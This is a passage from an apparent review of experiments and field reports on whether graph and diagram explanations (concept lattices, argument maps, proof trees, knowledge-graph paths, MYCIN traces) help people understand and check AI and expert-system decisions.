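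Size is a problem for line diagrams too. In the study by Tane and colleagues, the institute's records covered about 900 authors and more than 900 publications, and the lattice of who wrote what had 996 concepts. The researchers considered this lattice hardly practical to display, although it is far smaller than the lattice of the AwA2 image data. They therefore let the user define a smaller view with a query. In their example, a view of one research group's publications by people working on three topics had 28 concepts. Defining the view took less than a minute, but tidying the drawing for print took much longer.

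A query keeps the diagram readable, but the person has to know what to ask for. Like pruning, a query can leave out the case that matters. For example, a lattice of the approved applicants would not include C.

### Networks, formulas and plain English

In an earlier study, *A Comparison of Formal Knowledge Representation Schemes as Communication Tools*, Nosek and Roth (1990) compared semantic networks, the family of notations that includes conceptual graphs, with predicate logic. That comparison makes sense for people who design such systems. A loan officer, however, would never have used predicate logic, so her realistic alternative to a network is a sentence in ordinary language.

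In *An Evaluation Framework for Controlled Natural Languages* (2009), Kuhn compared sentences in Attempto Controlled English, a restricted form of English that serves as a formal language, with sentences in a language closely based on an ontology notation designed to be easy to read. For example, "Every man buys nothing but presents" in Attempto Controlled English corresponds to "man SubTypeOf buys only present" in the other language. The 64 participants were students or graduates with no higher education in computer science or logic.

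The experiment also used pictures, which Kuhn calls *ontographs*, but did not compare them with the two languages. Each picture showed a small world of people and objects. For example, an arrow from John to Mary with the symbol for "helps" meant that John helps Mary. Participants saw a picture and ten statements in one of the languages, and marked each statement true, false or "don't know". Then they did the same with a new picture and the other language.

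Kuhn chose pictures because they look nothing like either language. In earlier experiments, participants had to match a formal statement with a paraphrase in ordinary English, and could often do so by spotting similar words. They could also misunderstand both in the same way and still get the answer right. Someone who consistently sorts true statements about a picture from false ones has almost certainly understood both the statements and the picture.

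The participants classified 91.4 per cent of the statements correctly in controlled English and 86.3 per cent in the formal language, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Nearly all of the difference came from two of the four groups of statements. It was statistically significant for only one of these, which contained simple general statements such as the one about presents (95.3 against 81.3 per cent). People also needed less time to learn and use the controlled English, just under 14 minutes compared with more than 18 for the formal language. Kuhn limited the learning phase to 16 minutes per language and leaves open how longer study would change the results.

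The scores show incidentally that people can read a simple network very well. Participants classified over 85 per cent of the statements correctly, which they couldn't have done without understanding the pictures, and they rated the pictures between "easy" and "very easy" to understand. A conceptual graph of a single fact, such as "Bo guarantees Ann's loan", isn't much harder to read than one of these pictures.

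Unlike a conceptual graph, an ontograph can't express a general rule, so "every man loves Mary" requires an arrow from each man, and Kuhn considers the notation impractical beyond about 50 people, objects and arrows. It also has no sign for "not", because anything the picture doesn't show is false. A reader who made the same assumption about a conceptual graph could conclude that something is false when the graph just doesn't record it.

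Kuhn distinguishes his pictures from Peirce's existential graphs and Sowa's conceptual graphs, which he says are not designed to be intuitive and "have to be learned". He didn't test this claim, which is an experienced designer's judgement. Baget and Mugnier mention developers who made a similar judgement when they decided to keep fully general conceptual graphs away from their experts. Kuhn's results give some reason to think that the developers could have offered those experts sentences for the rules and kept the drawings for the facts.

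Some of Kuhn's statements were false, so his participants had to find errors, but they could rely on the picture because it defined what was true in the test. Tane and colleagues also asked people only to find items in the institute's data, not to question the data. An officer who checks a loan system has to consider whether the diagram itself is wrong, and a high score on either test doesn't show how well she would do that.

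## Experiments on whether graph explanations improve human judgement

A loan officer can read a diagram correctly and still accept the wrong decision it explains. Few experiments have tested whether diagrams help people catch such decisions. More often, researchers ask people which explanation they like or whether they feel they understand it. The experiments below used argument maps, proof trees, networks of books and paths through knowledge graphs. None used a concept lattice or a conceptual graph in the strict sense.

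### Four ways to count trust

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, measure trust calibration in four ways. Each of their participants answered 15 questions and saw a *rationale* for each one, an argument for one of the possible answers. Ten of the rationales argued for the right answer and five for a wrong one. Suppose that a participant accepts eight of the ten correct rationales and follows two of the five wrong ones. She rejects the other three wrong rationales, and in two of those cases she chooses the right answer herself. Her scores are:

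| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | correct rationales accepted and wrong ones rejected, out of all | (8 + 3)/15 = 0.73 |
| Over-trust | wrong rationales followed, out of the wrong ones | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Under-trust | correct rationales rejected, out of the correct ones | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Error correction | wrong rationales replaced with the right answer, out of the wrong ones | 2/5 = 0.40 |

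The appropriate trust score can be misleading by itself. Someone who accepted all 15 rationales without reading them would score 10/15, or 0.67, not far below 0.73. The other measures would reveal the problem, since this person would score 1 on over-trust and 0 on error correction.

### Argument maps against text

Graphionale is a program that uses the language model GPT-5.4 to draw the argument for an answer as a map. The boxes contain premises, intermediate conclusions and the answer, and coloured lines show which boxes support or count against others. The ten people who helped design the maps complained about boxes with whole sentences and diagrams too large for the screen, so each box now has only a few words, often in the form of a knowledge-graph link such as "5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty". The full sentence appears when the reader points at the box.

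For comparison, the program also produced a text version of each map, with headings and bullet points. Because the two versions had the same content, this experiment isolates the effect of format better than the other experiments here.

The 204 participants, recruited online in the United States, formed four groups of 46 to 57 people. Two groups solved verbal puzzles, one with maps and one with text, and the other two solved visual puzzles in the same two formats. An easy verbal puzzle was to work out from a timetable when somebody could have gone to the park, and a hard one was to put seven objects in order. In the visual puzzles, participants had to work out the pattern in a grid of shapes with one missing. They answered each question unaided, then saw the rationale and gave a final answer.

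The figures below are the scores with maps minus the scores with text:

| Measure | Hard verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | +0.057 (not significant) | −0.165 |
| Over-trust | −0.199 | no significant change |
| Under-trust | no significant change | +0.186 |
| Error correction | +0.182 | −0.233 |

Each participant saw ten hard puzzles, four of them with a wrong rationale. On the hard verbal puzzles, over-trust was 0.199 lower among map readers, so they followed about 0.8 fewer of the four wrong rationales. That alone would have raised appropriate trust by 0.08, but it rose by only 0.057, which implies that map readers also rejected about 0.2 more of the six correct rationales. The maps apparently made people somewhat more sceptical in general, but mostly of the wrong rationales. On easy verbal puzzles, the maps made no difference to over-trust or error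 correction.

On the visual puzzles, people with maps made about 2.5 fewer appropriate decisions out of 15. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps made flawed arguments seem more credible than they were. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clearest increase was in the opposite mistake, rejecting correct rationales. Their other suggestion, that a box describing a pattern in words is hard to check against a picture, fits better. Participants asked for highlighting in the picture itself. They also spent less time on each puzzle with a map than with text (28 seconds against 37), so some may have given up on the map and kept their first answer.

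For both kinds of puzzle, the format that led to worse decisions got better ratings. People who solved verbal puzzles with maps were less satisfied than those who used text, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale, and found the task more demanding. For visual puzzles, map readers were more satisfied, by 0.74 points, and found the rationales more helpful. Each participant used only one format, so the preference is a difference between groups rather than a choice anyone made.

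Noticing errors may itself be unpleasant. In the group given verbal maps, one participant reported losing trust in the AI after finding a single mistake, and 23 per cent linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was accurate. Such reactions would lower the maps' scores in a satisfaction survey, although they are close to what an auditor would want.

The benefit also depended on how much participants said they enjoy demanding thinking. Those who enjoyed it more had a larger drop in over-trust, but also a larger rise in under-trust. When Wang and colleagues split the verbal groups in half by this trait, only the half that enjoyed such thinking more showed a reliable benefit.

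The experiment did not test whether the rationales faithfully record how a model reached its answer, because the program gave GPT-5.4 both the question and the answer and asked for an argument. The researchers had supplied the wrong answers.

This also made errors easier to find. In a sample of 60 rationales for wrong answers, half contained a wrong conclusion and 43 per cent contained false or invented evidence, while almost none of the rationales for right answers had such flaws. The credit-history explanation given to the applicant refused because of her postcode had no such flaws either, so a clear map of it would not help the officer notice anything wrong.

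### Proofs, and reasons why something doesn't follow

People write many ontologies in *description logics*, a family of logics with statements such as "every professor is a researcher". A program that derives a conclusion from an ontology can print a proof, which is naturally a graph. The tool described in *Evonne* (2022) draws the proof as a tree, with coloured points for statements and grey points for the steps between them, and lets the reader collapse parts of it. The derivation of Ann's eligibility would make a small tree of this kind. A correct proof establishes its conclusion if the premises are true, so these experiments mainly test whether people can use the proof.

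People prefer proofs that are short and drawn as trees. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and Hirsch, in *In the Head of the Beholder*, compared trees with text and varied the proofs' length and interactivity. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, in *In the Heart of the Beholder* (July 2026), look back on four earlier studies and report a clear preference for shorter proofs and for trees over text, especially among participants who were good at logic. They add that they had found it difficult to draw conclusions from anything they could measure. The ten experienced users interviewed for *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) also tended to like short proofs with simple steps. When they compared two kinds of proof, six preferred the less detailed kind, one preferred the more detailed kind, and three saw no difference.

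Their newer work includes explaining why a conclusion doesn't follow, which proofs can't do. This matters for applicants a bank turns down. Suppose Bo rents his home, so the program can't derive that Ann is eligible. It could explain this by *abduction*, which looks for facts that would make the conclusion follow if added, such as "Bo owns a home". Or it could give a *counterexample*, a possible situation in which all the stored facts and rules are true but Ann is not eligible.

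Borgwardt and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 63 students from a course in formal logic. One group saw counterexamples, another saw the results of abduction, and a third saw no explanation. After studying an example about pizzas or films, the students had to decide which of several similar statements followed.

| Group | Students | Average score out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 18 | 21.2 |
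| Counterexample | 24 | 21.5 |
| Abduction | 21 | 20.8 |

The differences are tiny and could easily be due to chance (p = .731). But the result doesn't show that the explanations are useless, because the students without any explanation already got 88 per cent of the answers right, which left little room for improvement (a *ceiling effect*). The researchers had also planned for 158 participants to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

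In interviews, 18 users of Protégé, a program for editing ontologies, had to repair ontologies from which an expected conclusion didn't follow, such as that a certain pizza is spicy. Sixteen preferred explanations by abduction to no help, and 15 preferred explanations by counterexample to no help. Ten liked abduction better than counterexamples, and six the reverse. Abduction has an obvious advantage in this task because it lists possible repairs. The reported results cover preferences, not whether people repaired the ontologies faster or better.

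Another experiment tested whether people who know a subject need to see less of a proof. Each of the 95 participants, recruited online, used Evonne to read two proofs written in ordinary sentences. One was about magical artefacts and the other about a science-fiction world, so nobody could know the subject beforehand. Before reading one of the proofs, each participant watched a video explaining the background to about half of its steps. The proofs started folded, and participants opened the steps they wanted to see.

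The video made no significant difference to the number of clicks, the rated difficulty or the time. Eighty of the 95 participants answered all the questions about the proofs correctly, but this may not show that ordinary people can read proof trees. Interviews with seven further participants, who had some background in logic, revealed that people could pass the test by following the wording of the questions without looking at the proof. The instructions were also partly contradictory, since participants had to study the proof but open as little of it as possible. Some of the seven opened every step despite having seen the video, because they doubted what they had learned from it. Everyone in this experiment was given a tree, so it can't show whether trees work better than text.

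### Recommended books and papers

In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) first interviewed 12 people, showing them a book recommendation with a graph of readers and the books they had read. Most participants judged the recommendation by the book's author or genre, which the graph left out, and looked at similarities with other readers later, if at all. The researchers therefore drew a new graph of books only. Colours marked common features such as genre, and lines joined books that had readers in common.

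They then showed 66 people three explanations of the same recommendation: this graph, a sentence and a bar chart. The sentence named three books from the person's reading history and described the recommended book as similar to them. The bar chart, made with the SHAP method, showed how much each feature of the book contributed. Participants rated all three explanations and then ranked them.

The graph came first most often, with 29 of 66 first places (44 per cent), which Delarue and colleagues incorrectly call a majority. People found the graph and the sentence about equally usable, and the bar chart less usable. But the sentence scored significantly higher than the graph on "objective understanding" (p = .046).

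The name of that measure is misleading, because participants rated how far they agreed with three statements about the recommender rather than answering questions with right and wrong answers. The statements were that it chose the book for its similarity to their earlier choices, that preferences shared with other readers counted only a little, and that the book's popularity mattered. The sentence practically contains the first statement, so a person could agree with it just by repeating what she had read. The graph's lines stood for shared readers, which gave anyone who understood them a reason to disagree with the second statement. The lower score may partly reflect a correct reading of a different explanation, so the result is weak evidence that text helps people understand a recommender better.

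Purificato, Manikandan and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Explainable Interfaces for a Knowledge Graph-Based Recommender System*, combined a sentence with a graph to explain recommendations. Their program recommends research papers to the staff of an institute for textbook research. It ranks papers by the average of three scores, which measure how similar a paper and a researcher are in topics, in interests and activities, and in departments.

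Purificato and colleagues had 23 researchers try two ways of explaining a paper recommendation. One display named the most important of the three scores behind the recommendation in a sentence and showed a path through the knowledge graph from the researcher to the paper. The other showed the average score as a percentage and the three scores as a bar chart. Participants rated the sentence higher than the percentage and the path higher than the bar chart, and several with a humanities background had trouble with the percentages and charts. Purificato and colleagues conclude that the sentence and path were more effective, but they measured only participants' opinions.

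The less popular display was arguably more faithful because it showed all three numbers that determined a paper's rank, whereas the sentence mentioned only one. The researchers say the system followed the path to reach the paper, but their ranking formula only averages the scores and contains no path. One person in the humanities found the whole system's transparency "a little scary" and became more critical of its quality, so here, as with the verbal maps, an explanation can work as intended and still make people less comfortable.

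### Paths for predicted facts

Xu, Ben Rim and colleagues (2024) interviewed five people to learn what users want from explanations of predicted facts (*A Human-Centric Evaluation Platform for Explainable Knowledge Graph Completion*). The explanations came from Gradient Rollback, an existing method that records how each known fact changes the model's vectors during training and can then list the facts that most influenced a prediction. For the prediction that Angela is Marco's sister, the list included the fact that Charlotte is Colin's sister. That fact may well have influenced the vector for "sister of", but it is useless to someone who wants to know about Angela. The interviewees looked for a path connecting the two people in the prediction. They found it helpful to see two or three facts and confusing to see more than ten.

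Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion*, developed a method called GradPath to supply such paths. In the same example, it gives two facts: Angela is Pierre's daughter, and Marco is Pierre's son. To choose a path, the program does roughly the following:

1. Collect short paths of known facts between the two entities.
2. Use the records from training to estimate how the model's vectors would differ without the facts in each path.
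3. Recalculate the probability of the predicted fact, and of each step along the path, with the altered vectors.
4. Show the path whose absence would lower these probabilities most.

A fully faithful answer would require retraining the model without each path, which takes too long. Errors in the program's estimates can add up along a path, and Di Mauro and colleagues acknowledge that GradPath may be less faithful than Gradient Rollback. They accept this in exchange for explanations that people find convincing. They did not delete paths and retrain the model to measure the loss in faithfulness.

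In the experiments, people saw predicted facts with explanations from either GradPath or Gradient Rollback and judged whether each prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. In a test on family relations, 23 of the researchers' colleagues judged 83 per cent of the predictions correctly with GradPath and 35 per cent with Gradient Rollback. Xu and colleagues report the same result without naming the methods, so the two reports count as one result. In a test on more varied facts from Wikidata, 55 people recruited online judged 58.0 per cent correctly with GradPath and 44.7 per cent with Gradient Rollback.

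The score of 35 per cent is below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, possibly because the researchers counted "not sure" as a wrong answer. "Not sure" is a sensible reply to facts about Charlotte and Colin, so a large part of the gap could come from people who declined to judge rather than people whom Gradient Rollback misled.

The online participants chose from five graded answers, which allows a better comparison. Di Mauro and colleagues scored the answers from 1 for a confident "yes" to −1 for a confident "no" and measured their distance from the truth, coded as 1 or −1. Someone who always chose "can't assess" would have an average error of 1.

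| Average error | Gradient Rollback | GradPath |
|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Facts from Wikidata | 0.98 | 0.80 |

By this measure the paths still help, but much less. For the Wikidata facts, people given Gradient Rollback explanations scored barely better than if they had declined to answer every time. The figures also cover only attentive participants. Of the 105 people recruited online for each test, the researchers kept 26 in the first and 55 in the second. They excluded anyone who failed simple check questions or gave the same verdict on everything.

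This experiment compares two selections of facts. The online form showed both methods' explanations as a list and as a drawing, so the drawing can't account for the difference in results. No group saw the predictions alone, or with a path from a search that ignored the model. Such a search might have done just as well, because the facts about Pierre show that Angela is Marco's sister whatever the model did. If the model had wrongly predicted that she was his aunt, the same facts would have shown the mistake. The paths helped people judge the predictions, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model based its predictions on them.

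### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Graph compared with | Liked better | Effect on understanding | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, verbal | same content as text | text | no significant difference in ratings | graph better on hard puzzles |
| Wang and colleagues, visual | same content as text | graph | no significant difference in ratings | graph worse |
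| Earlier studies of proofs | text | short trees | no clear result | not tested |
| Delarue and colleagues | sentence, bar chart | graph | sentence rated higher than graph | not tested |
| Purificato and colleagues | percentage and bar chart | sentence with path | sentence with path rated higher | not tested |
| Di Mauro and colleagues | influential but scattered facts | path | not tested separately | path better |

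The clearest conflict in preferences is between readers of book recommendations, who ranked the graph first most often, and people solving verbal puzzles, who were less satisfied with maps. One likely reason is that the puzzles took more work. Delarue and colleagues asked people to look at a graph and rate it in a survey of about ten minutes, while Wang and colleagues paid people to solve 15 puzzles, which took 47 minutes on average. A graph can be attractive to look at but tiring to work with. Delarue and colleagues suggest that visual complexity may have made their graph more interesting.

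The two groups also answered different questions. People who rank several explanations side by side can favour the one that looks most informative, while people who have used a single format for most of an hour report how it felt to use, including any errors they had to untangle. A company that used either method to choose its explanations could easily pick the wrong one. For visual puzzles, for example, it would choose the maps.

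Decisions improved when the explanation contained the steps a person needed to check the answer. To check the order of seven objects, a person has to combine several statements, and the lines of a map show which statements belong together. To check that two people are siblings, a person needs to know their parents. But in the visual puzzles, the evidence was in the picture, so readers had to translate every box back into shapes before they could check it.

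Only the puzzle experiment isolates the effect of drawing an explanation instead of writing it, and each of its puzzles has one right answer that a patient reader can work out alone. A loan officer who sees a map of reasons for approving Ann's loan can check whether the reasons fit together, but can't tell from the map whether Ann will repay it, and may not find out for years.

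## Reports from systems in use

People using a system at work may have less time to study its explanations than people in an experiment, for example because a patient is waiting. Most reports of systems in use come from the people who built them, who know the systems best but also have reason to think well of them. The developers of MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, were unusually frank about what went wrong.

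### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It used rules from experts, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. To identify an organism, the program searched for rules that could do so, then for the facts those rules needed, and it prompted the doctor for any it couldn't derive.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and displays the rule that needs the missing fact. Typing WHY again moves up to the next goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down to the basis for a fact. When the doctor asks how the program established one of the three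 facts, a laboratory staining result, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question that the doctor had answered.

MYCIN could give these answers because it kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded. The answers were therefore faithful, like the derivation of Ann's eligibility. However, the developers had written their own knowledge of how the program selected rules into the explanation routines, so a later change to the selection could have made the explanations wrong.

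A trace like this can expose a mistake. In another consultation, the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, and the doctor says no. Two rules then lead the program to conclude with complete certainty that the patient has not received steroids, though the doctor never mentioned them. If the patient is taking steroids, a doctor who asks HOW can see which rule produced the error.

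### What one rule left out

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, explains why this was harder than he had expected. One of his examples is Rule 543. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving steroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria. A student might ask four questions about it:

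| Question | Answer | In the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you need to know about steroids? | Rule 543 uses this fact to identify the organism. | yes |
| Why do steroids point to *E. coli*? | They weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. | no |
| Why establish meningitis before asking whether the infection is bacterial? | The rule's author chose that order as part of a diagnostic strategy. | no |
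| Why consider alcoholism before steroids? | The program tries rules in numerical order, and the rule about alcoholism is number 535. | no |

The last answer has no medical content, since the numbers only reflect the order in which somebody entered the rules. A student watching the program could easily mistake that order for good practice.

The missing justifications also matter to experienced doctors. Another rule advises against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this is the reason for the rule can break it when the infection might kill the child, but the rule doesn't include the reason.

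Clancey found that doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. A trace may therefore match an expert's conscious steps without giving a reader enough to judge them. Convenient justifications can also be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but the rule is sound and the phrase still helps people remember it.

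Clancey analysed the rules and did not compare groups of students. His analysis is good evidence for this purpose because anyone can inspect a rule and see that the justification is missing. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the developers' own summary, adds that the rules did not distinguish between causes, definitions and coincidences. If left-handed people had happened to catch *E. coli* more often at one hospital, a rule about this would have looked just like a rule stating a biological fact. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been a better label.

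### What doctors asked for and what they used

MYCIN's developers believed that doctors would reject advice without explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 requirements for programs that advise doctors, on a scale from −2 to +2. The physicians apparently cared more about explanations than about perfect accuracy. The ability to explain decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, while "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" averaged −0.45.

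The sample was not typical of the profession. Of the 146 doctors, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a group of 149 doctors with links to Stanford, of whom 41 per cent replied. Edward Shortliffe had also helped to build MYCIN. Teach and Shortliffe see no reason to expect a markedly different result nationwide, though they concede in a footnote that they can't generalise with certainty. The doctors were rating what they wanted from a system, so the survey doesn't show whether they would have read the explanations or caught more errors with them.

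MYCIN provides no evidence on that question, because doctors never used it routinely. Its developers planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978, even though they considered its decisions excellent. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons. Most doctors seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on, and type in laboratory results that other computers already held, and a session could take up to an hour. Better explanations would not have removed any of these obstacles. The developers also admit that they relied on intuition about the value of explanations, which only controlled studies in a clinic could have proved.

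Their next program, ONCOCIN, did reach a clinic. From May 1981, cancer specialists at Stanford used it to manage chemotherapy under experimental treatment plans. The screen imitated the paper form they had filled in by hand, and a field at the top showed a brief justification for the recommended dose. A session took five to seven minutes. At first, doctors had to give reasons even for tiny changes to a dose, such as rounding to the nearest pill size. After complaints, the developers removed this requirement for small changes.

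ONCOCIN's developers report that the system became more attractive as soon as they added a small printer for progress notes, because doctors no longer had to dictate them. Case reports are valuable because they can reveal such needs, which a laboratory experiment on explanations would probably have missed. Their main weakness is that they don't isolate the effect of each part of a system. ONCOCIN combined dose advice, justifications, printed notes and a data manager who was always on hand to help, so its continued use can't show that the justifications improved anyone's decisions.

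### Line diagrams prepared in advance

TOSCANA, a program developed at Darmstadt University of Technology, lets people explore a database through line diagrams. Eklund, Groh and colleagues, in *A Contextual-Logic Extension of TOSCANA*, demonstrate it with 75 domestic flights in Austria. For this example they chose seven scales, including connections and days of the week. A user works through the diagrams step by step:

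1. She chooses "Connections", and the program places each flight number below its departure and arrival airports.
2. She selects the point with the nine flights from Vienna to Innsbruck.
3. She zooms into it with the diagram for days and finds that three of the nine flights run on Saturdays.

She could also ask for a nested diagram, which shows a small diagram of the days inside each point of the larger one. Either way, she avoids the enormous lattice she would get by combining all the attributes at once.

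The system reads the flight numbers from the database when a user opens a diagram, so they are as current as the data. People have to prepare the diagrams in advance because, as Eklund and colleagues explain, a program generally can't produce readable ones automatically. Users therefore can't discover patterns in attributes that no diagram covers.

Eklund and colleagues, who include Wille, list applications in medicine, psychology, linguistics, engineering and several other fields, and write that the diagrams have proved useful in many of them. This is the developers' own assessment. The range of subjects shows that the method is adaptable, but the flight example involves no users, so unlike the tests of Mail-Sleuth, it doesn't show how well people manage with the diagrams. Eklund and colleagues also note that concept hierarchies alone are often not enough, and propose adding concept graphs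 to show relations such as a flight's departure from an airport.

### Police reports in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam work used lattices to examine decisions that people had already made. Elzinga, Poelmans and colleagues (2009) reported in *Detecting Domestic Violence* that over 90 per cent of the information from police inquiries was in unstructured text. In *Retrieval of criminal trajectories with an FCA-based approach*, Poelmans, Elzinga and colleagues (2013) used 4,814 police reports for a case study on domestic violence, to look for indicators that would help the police recognise new cases.

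The researchers browsed the reports using the concept lattice and a *self-organising map*, which places similar reports close together. They used both to look for patterns that distinguish domestic violence from other violence, and relied on expert knowledge to decide where to look next.

A lattice can reveal a problem with labels. Suppose two reports both mention a former partner and a threat, but an officer has labelled only one of them as domestic violence. Both reports lie below the concept with the attributes "former partner" and "threat", but only one also lies below "domestic violence". An analyst can read the two reports to judge whether an officer made a mistake or the definition doesn't settle such cases.

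*An exploration into the power of Formal Concept Analysis for domestic violence analysis* reports that the Amsterdam researchers concluded that part of the problem was the Dutch police's definition of domestic violence, which was not always as clear as it should have been and so was hard to apply. People can check this kind of finding without trusting the diagram, by reading the definition and the reports. It is probably the best example here of a lattice helping people to find a fault.

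It is less clear how much the lattice contributed. The analysts also had the map, and they might have found the same problem by reading a few hundred reports at random. Poelmans, Viaene and colleagues go further and call formal concept analysis a potentially powerful instrument for improving police work. One of them, Paul Elzinga, worked for the Amsterdam police, so this is not an outside evaluation. Showing an improvement would require measuring whether officers labelled new reports more consistently afterwards, preferably compared with officers given a clearer definition without any lattices.

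Auditors could use the same approach to check an AI system that labels reports. The lattice would show where the system treated similar reports differently, but not why. The rules that Radja and colleagues derived from a classifier's outputs have the same limitation.

### Conceptual graphs behind the text

Conceptual graphs can also be used to produce explanations that readers see only as text. In *Some Insights Towards a Unified Semantic Representation of Explanation*, Baaj, Poli and Ouerdane (2019) write that most explanations in the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s took the form of conceptual graphs. (MYCIN, which filled in sentence templates, was an exception.) They propose a related kind of graph as a common format for explanations from all AI systems. One program would extract the reasons for an output, a second would store them as a graph, and a third would turn the graph into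 sentences.

This would spare readers the notation, and developers could test the content of an explanation separately from its wording. But if the first program extracted the wrong reasons, the third would still produce fluent sentences from them. Baaj and colleagues acknowledge that the format can't yet express "or" and handles time and space less well than some existing systems.

Martin (2024), in *No Explanation Without (Fuzzy) Representation*, makes a similar case for cyber-security, where analysts have to examine large amounts of data quickly. His graphs are "fuzzy", meaning that a statement can be true to a degree. He argues that they can represent knowledge of the field and illustrates how a program can derive new knowledge from them. Both papers are about what the notation can express, not whether analysts who work with it make better decisions.

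### The work of keeping a graph correct

People had to build the representation for every system described here, and most systems also needed people to keep it up to date. MYCIN's medical knowledge went out of date within five years of the end of active work, largely because new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. The program could still have explained its advice faithfully, but the advice would have been outdated. Two of the experts who had worked on it were also leaving Stanford just when it needed more knowledge about other infections.

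New experts would have found the rules hard to revise. One rule divides the protein level in the spinal fluid into five ranges and gives, for each range, the strength of the evidence for or against several types of meningitis. An expert told Clancey the principle behind it, which is that a low level suggests a virus and a high level suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. The rule contains only the numbers, so a newcomer who wanted to change one would first have to work out the principle. When Clancey's group reorganised the rules for a new program, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who wrote them to establish what the parts of each rule were for.

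ONCOCIN was easier to start because written treatment plans already contained much of what it needed, but specialists still had to add their own judgement about unusual cases, and 29 people contributed to the design. For their survey of research papers, Poelmans and colleagues instead began by compiling a thesaurus of search terms from expert knowledge and grouping the terms by meaning. They then looked for gaps and oddities in the resulting lattices and corrected the thesaurus, since a blank in the table could be the result of a missing search term.

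Recording the reasons for each rule would make later revisions easier, but it adds to the initial work. Clancey warns that it may turn the expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", who needs patience, tools and considerable help. The reasons also need maintenance. If researchers discredit one, as they did with the explanation about bacteria eating glucose, somebody has to correct it even though the rule stays the same.
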